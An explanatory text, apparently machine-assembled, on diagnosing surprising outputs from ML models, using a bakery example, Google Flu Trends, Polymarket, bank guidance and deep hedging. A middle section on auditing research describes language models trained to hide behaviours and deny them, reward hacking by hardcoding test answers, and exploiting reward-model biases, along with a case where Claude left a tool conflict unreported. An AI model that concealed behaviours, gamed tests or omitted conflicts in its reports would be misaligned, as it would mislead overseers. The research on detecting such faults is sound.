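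A heatmap can also look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which replaces the trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. In the formula above, the gradients are the weights 0.9 and 0.1, so new weights would give new attributions. If a method produces much the same map for a random network, it can't help debug the trained one. A second test makes the same comparison with a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that maps from some methods, such as guided backpropagation, depended on neither the parameters nor the training data.

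*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the first test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A method's failure on one set of images is therefore not conclusive.

Planting a known fault is a more direct test. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), attribution methods revealed that a network relied on a misleading part of the image, but they did not clearly distinguish mislabelled training examples from normal ones. Some methods gave the same map even when the parameters in the network's higher layers changed, so they would probably miss damage there. People using the maps to judge whether a model was reliable relied mainly on its predictions.

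Those researchers knew what they had planted, but *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considered users who do not know what to look for. The methods it tested were ineffective for these users, especially when the misleading signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also raised false alarms about models that did not rely on the signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may work even in this setting, but acknowledges that researchers have no agreed way to compare them. This evidence suggests that heatmaps are more useful for checking a suspected signal than for finding an unknown one.

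### Which training examples mattered

Influence functions trace an output back to the training data. They estimate what would happen if developers removed one training example and trained again, without doing the retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the method from statistics to neural networks. For n training examples, the effects of removing example z are approximately:

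```
change in the parameters                    ≈   (1/n) × H⁻¹ g_z
change in the loss on the surprising case   ≈   (1/n) × g_case · H⁻¹ g_z
```

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on example z, which measures how much that loss changes when the parameters change slightly, and g_case is the same gradient for the surprising case. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

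Suppose a model has one parameter, its forecast, and learns from four similar days with sales of 200, 190, 210 and 40. If the loss is half the squared error, the best forecast is the average, 160, and H is 1. The gradient for the day with 40 sales is 160 − 40 = 120, so the formula predicts that removing that day will raise the forecast by 120/4 = 30, to 190. The forecast would actually rise to 200, the average of the other three days. The formula is an approximation for small changes to the data, and this change removes a quarter of it. With 100 days in the data and the same gradient, the estimated change would be 1.20 and the true change 1.21.

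To check the method, Koh and Liang took a handwritten digit that a logistic regression had misclassified. They retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential training images, one at a time, and the actual changes closely matched the predictions. They also tested a neural network, but continued training from its existing weights each time, so that test does not show what training from scratch without the image would have produced.

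The most influential training examples are not always the most similar. Koh and Liang found that many training images with the correct label made the error on a test image worse. A developer who only looked up similar past cases could miss such examples.

For the bakery, influence functions could help identify a method error in the data. If the most influential training days are those with the broken oven, the developers should leave them out and refit. If they are days when other shops lost their passing trade, the network may be responding to a similar event. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a test in which Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples, and influence functions helped find these errors, which are the kind of fault that attribution had trouble with.

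Influence functions are less suited to detecting a training failure because their derivation assumes that the optimiser found the parameters with the lowest average loss and that the loss has a single minimum. Koh and Liang argue that the estimates remain useful when these assumptions fail, but a developer should still test the training run first.

### Forecasts as weighted averages of the past

Economists often justify a forecast by comparing the present with an earlier episode. *Explaining Machine Learning-Based Forecasts Through Historical Analogies* (Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel, 2025) shows that forecasts from linear regressions, neural networks and some models built from decision trees can be rewritten as such comparisons. Each forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with larger weights on periods the model treats as similar to the present.

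The straight line fitted to y = x² at x = 1 and x = 2 is a small example. Its slope was 1.80, so its forecast at x = 3 is 5.4. The same forecast in terms of the two past outcomes, 1 and 4, is:

```
weight on each outcome  =  3 × x / (1² + 2²)

forecast  =  (3 × 1 / 5) × 1  +  (3 × 2 / 5) × 4
          =  0.6 × 1  +  1.2 × 4   =   5.4
```

The weights need not add up to 1, and in some models they can be negative, which means that a period is unlike the present. The weighted sum equals the forecast exactly, but the forecast is still wrong because the true value is 9.

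Goulet Coulombe and colleagues applied the method to American inflation in 2021, using models trained on data from 1961 to 2019. A neural network built around the relation between inflation and economic slack identified the surge early. In the first quarter of 2021, it gave the most weight to the second quarter of 1979, when the second oil crisis began. A model built from boosted decision trees put more weight on the previous 30 years, when inflation was low and stable, and predicted only a modest rise above 2%. By the second quarter of 2022, when inflation peaked, both models weighted the 1970s heavily.

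An economist surprised by the network's forecast in early 2021 could have used the weights to identify a specific question, whether energy prices and supply problems were similar to those of 1979, but would have needed other evidence to answer it. Both models had an understandable historical analogy, and an economist who expected inflation to be temporary would probably have found the wrong analogy more convincing.

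### Features and attribution graphs

Activations are the numbers that a network's hidden units produce for a given input. One unit rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are meaningful patterns across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that rewrites a set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

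*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into ordinary text. One language model describes an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that the second model can rebuild the activation only if the description contains its information.

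Researchers at Anthropic used the method to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message containing the word "vodka". That word did not seem to be the cause, because the descriptions mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the reply was still in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". The model seemed to persistently treat the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language, so the cause was a method error.

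In another case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The text descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer while reading the question. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem and outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's result. From the transcript alone, the researchers could not have ruled out that Claude had misread the tool's result.

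The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several points in the text were more likely to be true. They recommend using the descriptions to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations with other methods.

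Even that role may be less valuable than it looks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two earlier Claude models a description of four behaviours from that work, including the language switching, but no access to activations. For every behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. A developer could have listed the likely causes without the tool, but would still have needed evidence to choose between them.

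### Comparing a model before and after further training

Developers who kept the old model after an update can run both versions on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other, a method called model diffing. To interpret the difference, they can look at which words it makes more likely. They can also exaggerate the update's effect by adding a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering.

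*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied this approach to models given a small amount of extra training on one subject. The differences often revealed the subject, even on unrelated text, but they revealed less when the training also included other material.

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. It learns one dictionary of features for both and identifies features that only one of them has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from models with different designs, then used steering to check whether the relevant features affected behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes from a small amount of extra training.

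Model diffing can help developers decide whether an update introduced a method error, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. It works best when the update is the only difference between the models. If the bakery retrained its network after the road closed, the comparison might show that the new version relies more on recent sales. This could be a sensible response to a changed environment or a harmful response to a month of bad records, and the activations would look the same in both cases.

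### Planted faults in language models

In *AuditBench*, the largest recent planted-fault test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. The investigator did 16 runs on each model with each tool.

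Ordinary conversation alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model under study, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The benefit of the five tools that did look inside the model depended on how the researchers had trained it.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average effect of internal tools on success |
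|---|---|---|
| From documents describing the behaviour | From examples of concealment | +6.7 points |
| From conversations showing the behaviour | From examples of concealment | Less than 1 point |
| From documents describing the behaviour | From examples of concealment and confession | −3.5 points |
| From conversations showing the behaviour | From examples of concealment and confession | −3.8 points |

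One internal tool, which steered models towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these. In other cases, a tool found the right clue but the investigator did not use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

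Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. But a tool that tried many openings for the model's answer, without access to its internals, succeeded in 15 of 16.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) suspected that planted faults are unrealistically easy to find. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

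| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk mixed into an ordinary stage of the model's training | 10.8% |
| Imitating the answers of another model with the quirk | 16.3% |

The second row is part of the first and covers the most realistic of the seven methods. A fault that arises in ordinary training may therefore be much harder to find than most planted ones. The quirks and the models were small, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. These oracles also compared each model with its original version. Tools generally did worse without such a comparison, and many real models have no suitable earlier version.

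Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more favourable result. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included invented research about the biases of reward models, the models that grade answers during training. It had learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reason. Investigators with the text descriptions could identify this underlying cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But investigators who could search only the earliest training data often found the invented research almost immediately, and the descriptions did not help them further. Investigators who had all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from a later stage and searched there.

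A newer approach brings out hidden behaviours by changing the model slightly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains a limited set of parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. This can reveal a hidden behaviour even if the investigator does not know what triggers it. The paper tests the approach only in controlled settings and does not compare it with other auditing methods.

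### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested internal tools on surprising outputs that arose naturally. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a piece of code containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 out of 30 attempts, Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

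An automated investigator ran thousands of such experiments, at about two dollars per behaviour. The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The edits had changed its frequency by either at least 50 percentage points or no more than 15. The predictor had either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools for looking inside the model: activation oracles, text descriptions or sparse autoencoders.

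None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 edits for Gemma, they changed the AUC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the settings, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The tools usually identified both the prompt feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. The cause appeared explicitly in the text descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

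Planted faults are easier to diagnose partly because extra training on a narrow subject can leave a concept in the activations that stands out because it is unrelated to the prompt. In the Gemma example, the cause was in the prompt, among many other possible causes. The experiment covered only behaviours that an edit to the prompt could explain, and it did not allow the predictor to alter the activations, so it does not show that internal tools are useless in general.

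### A second model to troubleshoot

Rudin and Carlson object to the common practice of explaining a complicated model by training a simple one to imitate it and then studying the imitation, such as a formula distilled from a hedging network. If the surprising output and the explanation disagree, either model may be wrong, so the developers have two models to troubleshoot. If the imitation were perfect, they could use it and discard the original. If it matches the original on 95% of cases, the surprising output may well be among the other 5%, because it is unusual.

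An imitation can also rely on different inputs from the original. Rudin and Carlson give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether people will commit further crimes. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model, found that race had a significant coefficient, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin and Carlson argue that COMPAS depends on age in a nonlinear way, and that the evidence for an effect of race disappears once the analysis allows for this. If one racial group is younger on average, a linear model's errors in fitting age can show up in the race coefficient.

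The objection applies to some tools more than others. Gradients and the weights on past outcomes are calculated from the original model, so they involve no imitation. But the text descriptions require two additional language models, and both can make mistakes.

Developers don't need to trust an explanation if it makes a prediction they can test by intervening on the original model. In the Gemma example, the explanation predicted that renaming the parameters would remove the error, and renaming them nearly did.

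Developers can also change the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description of Claude's activations mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that Claude had already chosen the next rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they made this change strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences. The result is good evidence that the description captured something that affected the rhyme, but not that the description was complete.

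Rudin's objection is stronger when no direct test is available. For example, developers may want to know whether a model represents a prompt as a possible test without showing this in its output, since this could change its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. As expected, signs of this in the descriptions became less common or stayed the same in every evaluation, but several of the differences were within the range of chance, and nobody can check the descriptions against what the model represents.

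### Internal evidence and the outside world

Even with a perfect explanation of the network's calculation, the bakery would not know whether to bake 40 loaves. Suppose the network receives recent sales of 30. The council may have closed the road, or the till may have failed to upload most of its sales, in which case the usual 200 customers will arrive tomorrow. The network, its training data and its inputs are the same in both cases, so every tool in this section gives the same results, even though the forecast is right in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

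Looking inside the network also doesn't reveal a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. The network's weights on past episodes, its features and its attribution graphs stay the same until new data reach the inputs or the developers retrain the network.

Explanations can still save time by showing which outside fact to check. Attribution traced 153 of the 160 missing loaves to recent sales, so the developers can start with the shop's till and the council's records. If attribution had pointed to a public holiday in the calendar, they would have checked the date.

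## Combining the tests and acting under uncertainty

Most of these tests rule out only some explanations, so developers usually have to combine the results of several. They often have to act before they are sure of the cause.

### Planning the refits

A good plan changes one ingredient at a time. The bakery's developers can train the network again with new seeds on the same data, train a simple benchmark model on the same data, and train the same network on older records and on records from after the surprising evening. Each new model then makes a forecast from the inputs that the original network received that evening. If the original training data ran up to that evening, the developers should expect roughly these forecasts:

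| Explanation | New seeds, same data | Benchmark, same data | Same network, older data | Same network, newer data | Looks the same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky training run | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | None of the others |
| Optimiser that fails with most seeds | 40 | 200 | 40 | 40 | Design fault |
| Fault in the network's design | 40 | 200 | 40 | 40 | Failing optimiser |
| Faulty records in the recent training data | 40 | 40 | 200 | 40 until someone repairs the fault | Real change |
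| Real change in the recent training data | 40 | 40 | 200 | 40 until the change ends | Faulty records |
| Low sales in that evening's inputs, true or false | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Wrong objective that the benchmark shares |

The developers can tell a failing optimiser from a design fault only with the earlier tests of training, such as training the network on invented records that it could reproduce exactly. Refitting cannot distinguish a real change from faulty records that mimic it, so someone has to compare the records with an outside source, such as the shop's flour orders.

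A refit on older data is also a new training run, so the developers should use several seeds and about the same number of examples for each dataset. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a lucky seed or a smaller dataset for the effect of older records. Even a careful refit has side effects. *Scaling ML Products At Startups* (Dhingra and Sood, 2023) repeats a well-known warning, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the developers remove one input, for example, training will also change the weights on the others.

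### Which test to run first

Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, work out the best order of checks for a broken device such as a printer. They assume that exactly one part is faulty and that each check shows whether its part is faulty. The troubleshooter then minimizes the expected cost by dividing each part's probability of being faulty by the cost of checking it, and checking the parts in order from the highest result to the lowest.

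| Suspected cause | Probability | Hours to check | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment change | 50% | 2 | 0.25 |
| Training failure | 20% | 10 | 0.02 |
| Method error | 30% | 30 | 0.01 |

With these invented figures, checking the environment first, then the training and then the method would take an expected 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 hours. Checking the training first, then the method and then the environment would take 10 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 35 hours. So the developers should call the council before they retrain anything.

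Breese and Heckerman also consider changing a device's configuration and observing what happens. Someone who cannot print over a network can try printing locally. Success rules out many faults in the computer, while failure makes them more likely. A refit works similarly, but it rarely settles the question completely.

### Relearning one part of a failing model

On the prediction market Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out according to the result of an event, such as whether Bitcoin passes a certain price. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) used records of 802,863 markets to predict trading volume from information available when a market opens. One model predicted whether a market would reach $1,000 in trades. On markets from the same period as its training data, it had an AUC of 0.940, where 0.5 is chance. When the training data ended in the fourth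 quarter of 2025, its AUC on later markets was only 0.577.

In the meantime, short recurring markets, such as bets on a cryptocurrency's price over 15 minutes, had multiplied on the platform, and 76.9% of the test markets used a form of question that was not in the training data. The AUC was 0.575 on these markets and 0.778 on markets with familiar question forms.

One part of the model turns a contract's text into features, such as its topic, and the other relates those features to trading volume. Mahrous retrained each part in turn on recent data, keeping the other as learned from past data. The table gives the R² of each combination on the same later markets. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of volume that the model explains.

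| Text features | Relationship from the past | Relationship relearned |
|---|---|---|
| From the past | 0.011 | 0.772 |
| Relearned | 0.249 | 0.773 |

Relearning only the relationship gave nearly all of the possible improvement. Relearning only the text features also helped, but new features added almost nothing once the relationship was up to date. If Mahrous had tried only the new features, the gain from 0.011 to 0.249 could have made outdated text features look like the main problem.

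Two other results point to a changed environment rather than a training failure or a design fault. A linear model trained on the same past markets also failed, with an AUC of 0.516, while the original method reached 0.940 again when Mahrous trained it on the later period. It is less clear that the relationship itself changed, because the model had no chance to learn one for the new forms of question. The lower AUC on familiar forms suggests some real change, although those markets may also be harder to rank.

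Rescaling the predictions to fit early data from the new period was a simpler repair, but it left the AUC at only 0.597 on the remaining markets, because it preserved the order of the predictions and that order was wrong. The relearned models also had the benefit of hindsight. Retraining every quarter, which the platform could have done at the time, gave an AUC of 0.64 to 0.71 during the 2025 transition and 0.907 by the second quarter of 2026.

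### Updating the probabilities

The developers can use Bayes' rule to combine results that favor different explanations. For each result, they multiply each explanation's current probability by the chance of seeing that result if the explanation were true. They then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the bakery's developers initially assign probabilities of 20% to training failure, 30% to method error and 50% to a changed environment. New seeds reproduce the forecast of 40, but a benchmark model trained on the same data does not.

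| | Training failure | Method error | Environment change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that new seeds reproduce the forecast | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the new seeds | 3% | 36% | 61% |
| Chance that the benchmark does not show it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability after both results | 5% | 67% | 28% |

The products after the new seeds are 0.02, 0.27 and 0.45, which add up to 0.74, so the probability of training failure falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 3%. The benchmark result is four times as likely under a method error as under an environment change, which is enough to make method error the more probable of the two.

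The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three causes produced the surprise, so the developers must already have ruled out a display fault and a mistaken expectation. The calculation also assumes that the results are independent given the cause. If the cause is a training failure, for example, the result from the new seeds does not affect the probability of each benchmark result.

Independence can easily fail. Suppose the developers run a second batch of seeds, which also gives 40, and multiply by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 again. Before the benchmark result, this would lower the probability of training failure from 3% to 0.3%. But if the first batch agreed because most starting points lead to the same poor solution, the second batch was almost certain to agree too, so it adds very little evidence.

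The likelihoods are also rough guesses. For example, a benchmark that uses only last year's sales would miss a road closure. If the chance of the benchmark missing a real change is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the final probabilities are about 4%, 47% and 49%, and method error is no longer clearly the most likely cause. Developers can improve their guesses by planting known faults in test models and counting how often each result occurs.

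### Two causes at once: Google Flu Trends

Assuming a single fault is reasonable for a printer because two parts seldom fail at the same time. Dhingra and Sood write that machine-learning products often have only one point of failure too, but Google Flu Trends probably had at least two.

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. According to *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries. In a test on data from 2007 to 2008, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The model then missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100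 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google closed the service in 2015.

In 2014, critics proposed both a method error, overfitting, and a change in the environment. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were bound to fit by chance. The engineers had already removed searches about high-school basketball, which follow the same seasons as flu but are unrelated to it. A model built this way partly detects winter, which would explain why it missed an outbreak outside the usual season.

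The environment changed because Google altered its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could increase flu-related searches even if flu had not increased. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold also closely tracked the model's errors.

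The 2009 failure came before the changes to the search engine, so they cannot explain it. But it was a failure of the first version of the model, so it does not prove that the second was also overfitted. The second version did have a method error of its own. Its error one week helped to predict its error the next, and Google did not use this to correct the estimates. Outsiders could not refit the model to measure the two causes, because Google never published the full list of search terms.

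They could still compare the model with a benchmark. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested the rule that this week's figure will equal the CDC's most recent one. From 2007 to 2015, the average error was 0.20 percentage points for the rule and 0.38 for Google's model. Because the CDC revises its figures, the researchers repeated the comparison with the figures it first published, and the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google's model. The searches still contained some useful information. In a separate comparison, the average error was 0.49 points for Google's model, 0.31 for a model based on past CDC reports and 0.23 for a combination of the two.

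The bakery's developers can allow for two causes acting at once by adding a fourth explanation to the Bayesian calculation. Say they give a 10% chance to a method error and an environment change together, and reduce the other three explanations to 18%, 27% and 45%. If the fourth explanation has likelihoods of 0.9 for the new seeds and 0.5 for the benchmark, its final probability is 13%. The chance that the environment changed, alone or together with a method error, is then 38%, compared with 28% if they assume a single cause.

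### Choosing what to do

The developers can roll back to an earlier version of the network, switch to the benchmark model, retrain on recent data, or wait. Rolling back is suitable if an update introduced the fault, but if the world has changed, the earlier version may be even more out of date. Waiting makes sense if better evidence will arrive soon and mistakes in the meantime would do little harm.

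Suppose that retraining on recent data costs 2 units if the environment changed and 10 otherwise, because the real fault would remain. Falling back on the benchmark always costs 4. If p is the probability that the environment changed, retraining is cheaper when:

```
2p + 10 × (1 − p)  <  4
          10 − 8p  <  4
                p  >  0.75
```

Under the single-cause assumption, p was 61% after the new seeds and 28% after the benchmark result. The fallback is the better choice at both points, so the second test did not change the decision, but it could have. If the benchmark had also forecast 40, p would have risen to 86%, and the expected cost of retraining would have been 3.1. The chance of that result was about 56% before the test, so running the test lowered the expected cost from 4 to about 3.5. It was worth running if it cost less than half a unit.

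The shop's decision about how many loaves to bake for tomorrow is separate from the developers' decision about the network, and it has a different threshold. At the earlier costs of 0.50 euros for an unsold loaf and 2 euros for a missed sale, baking 200 loaves when only 40 sell wastes 80 euros, while baking 40 when 200 customers come costs 320 euros. If those are the only two possibilities, baking 40 is cheaper only when the chance of a real collapse in demand is above 80%. At 28%, the shop should bake 200.

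### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Companies often automate the decision to retrain. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by two kinds of alarm. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other when a statistical test called ADWIN detected a change in the error rate. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives the average accuracy on simulated data after the relation between inputs and outcomes began to change.

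| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat both alarms when the change was sudden or gradual. The error threshold had used between 66% and 77% of its retrainings before anything changed, mostly in response to noise, and ADWIN often missed gradual changes. When changes recurred, the error threshold did slightly better than the schedule, but the difference could be due to chance. If the model also learned a little from every new example, the choice of policy hardly mattered.

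Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that outcomes arrive immediately, so the results may not carry over to a large network or to loans that take months to default. The results do suggest that a single rise in error is a poor reason to retrain. A change in the inputs can also be a poor reason. In a fraud dataset that Dasari considered using, 190 of 428 inputs had shifted, but the model's performance did not consistently get worse.

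Cohen and colleagues point out that training a financial model on only the recent past makes it less likely to be out of date but often leaves much less data to learn from. On Polymarket, training on the two most recent quarters worked about as well as training on the whole history, but few companies collect hundreds of thousands of new examples in six months.

### How retraining can make a data fault permanent

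Retraining is most dangerous when a fault in the data looks like a change in the world. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz et al., 2023) describes this problem at Meta, where models retrain every few hours or days. If a new version of the Facebook app breaks the sound on videos, the model that ranks posts receives wrong audio data and is then retrained on it. When engineers repair the sound, performance suffers again because the model has adapted to the faulty data.

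The usual check before release may not catch a model that has learned a fault in its training data. Meta tests each new version on a small part of the latest data, which probably contains the same fault, so the model can pass. Repairing a bug also often takes longer than retraining the models.

In the bakery, the fault could reinforce itself. Say 200 people still want bread, but the till uploads only one sale in five, so the records show 40. The developers assume that demand has fallen and retrain the network, which now forecasts 40. The shop bakes 40 loaves and sells them all, and the till uploads 8 of those sales. After more retraining, the forecast will be lower still. If someone repairs the till before that, the records will correctly show 40 sales, but not the 160 people who went home without bread.

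The developers can keep the old network, test the new one on records from before the suspected fault, and compare recent sales with an independent measure, such as the cash in the till. They should also note when the shop sells out. If they cannot rule out a fault, they can leave the suspect days out of the training data until they know more.

Blocking retraining too readily is also a problem, because the model in use becomes out of date. Meta's engineers once received an alert whenever the share of usable values for an input fell by more than 30%, but so many of the alerts were false that the engineers silenced them. Shankar and colleagues developed a method that groups related inputs and compares each day's data with many earlier days, so that ordinary weekend changes don't trigger an alert. On Instagram data, the share of its alerts that were correct was on average 2.1 times that of an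 existing method.

### Guidance for banks

For banks in the United States, the standard reference on managing faulty models was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026 and was issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old framework, so many internal procedures probably still refer to it.

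The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. Banks assess whether a model's design, assumptions and data are sound, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor it as products, clients and markets change. If a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the regulators suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. They also recommend "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts independent of the developers and with enough authority to get the model changed. Such experts could, for instance, question the likelihoods in a Bayesian calculation.

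When a model's performance departs meaningfully from expectations, the regulators expect banks to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. Banks may also apply an overlay, a correction to the model's output. The regulators do not prescribe a way to find the cause of the departure, although the right remedy depends on that cause. On Polymarket, for example, recalibration left the ranking as poor as before, and only retraining helped.

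The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and most AI models, including a neural network that hedges options, but not generative AI or AI agents. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

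## A worked diagnosis of a network that hedges less than the textbook formula

The owner of a call option on a share index can hedge it by selling the index short, which earns money when the index falls. The Black–Scholes delta sets the size of the short position, because it estimates how much the option's price changes for each one-point move in the index. Traders usually calculate delta from the implied volatility, which is the volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula reproduces the option's market price. The formula assumes that this volatility stays constant.

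Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained neural networks to hedge calls on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each network chose a new hedge every day for 21 trading days. Its inputs were the index level relative to the option's exercise price, the time left, the implied volatility and the current hedge, but not the delta. The design largely follows Mikkilä and Kanniainen (2023), in *Empirical deep hedging*, who trained on real market data instead of simulations. The networks learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

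```
daily reward  =  0.3 − 20 × (the day's loss, or zero if there was a gain)

no gain or loss on two days:        0.3 + 0.3   =   0.6
lose 0.1, then gain 0.1:           −1.7 + 0.3   =  −1.4
```

The reward is one-sided, because a gain earns nothing extra and cannot make up for an earlier loss.

Zernikov trained a separate network for each test year from 2015 to 2023. For 2022, Zernikov trained the network on data ending in 2020, selected the best version using 2021 data, and tested it only on 2022 data. Surprisingly, the network's average hedge was smaller than the formula's in every test year.

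| Test year | Formula's average hedge | Network minus formula | Change in reward | Change in downside variance | Change in ordinary variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.492 | −0.036 | +1.946 | −55% | −16% |
| 2016 | 0.490 | −0.035 | +1.302 | −35% | −3% |
| 2017 | 0.530 | −0.009 | +0.409 | −15% | +21% |
| 2018 | 0.560 | −0.026 | +0.523 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | 0.560 | −0.027 | +1.205 | −43% | −17% |
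| 2020 | 0.526 | −0.052 | −0.498 | −49% | −1% |
| 2021 | 0.531 | −0.033 | +1.674 | −36% | +15% |
| 2022 | 0.486 | −0.045 | −1.905 | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | 0.696 | −0.019 | +0.095 | −15% | +69% |

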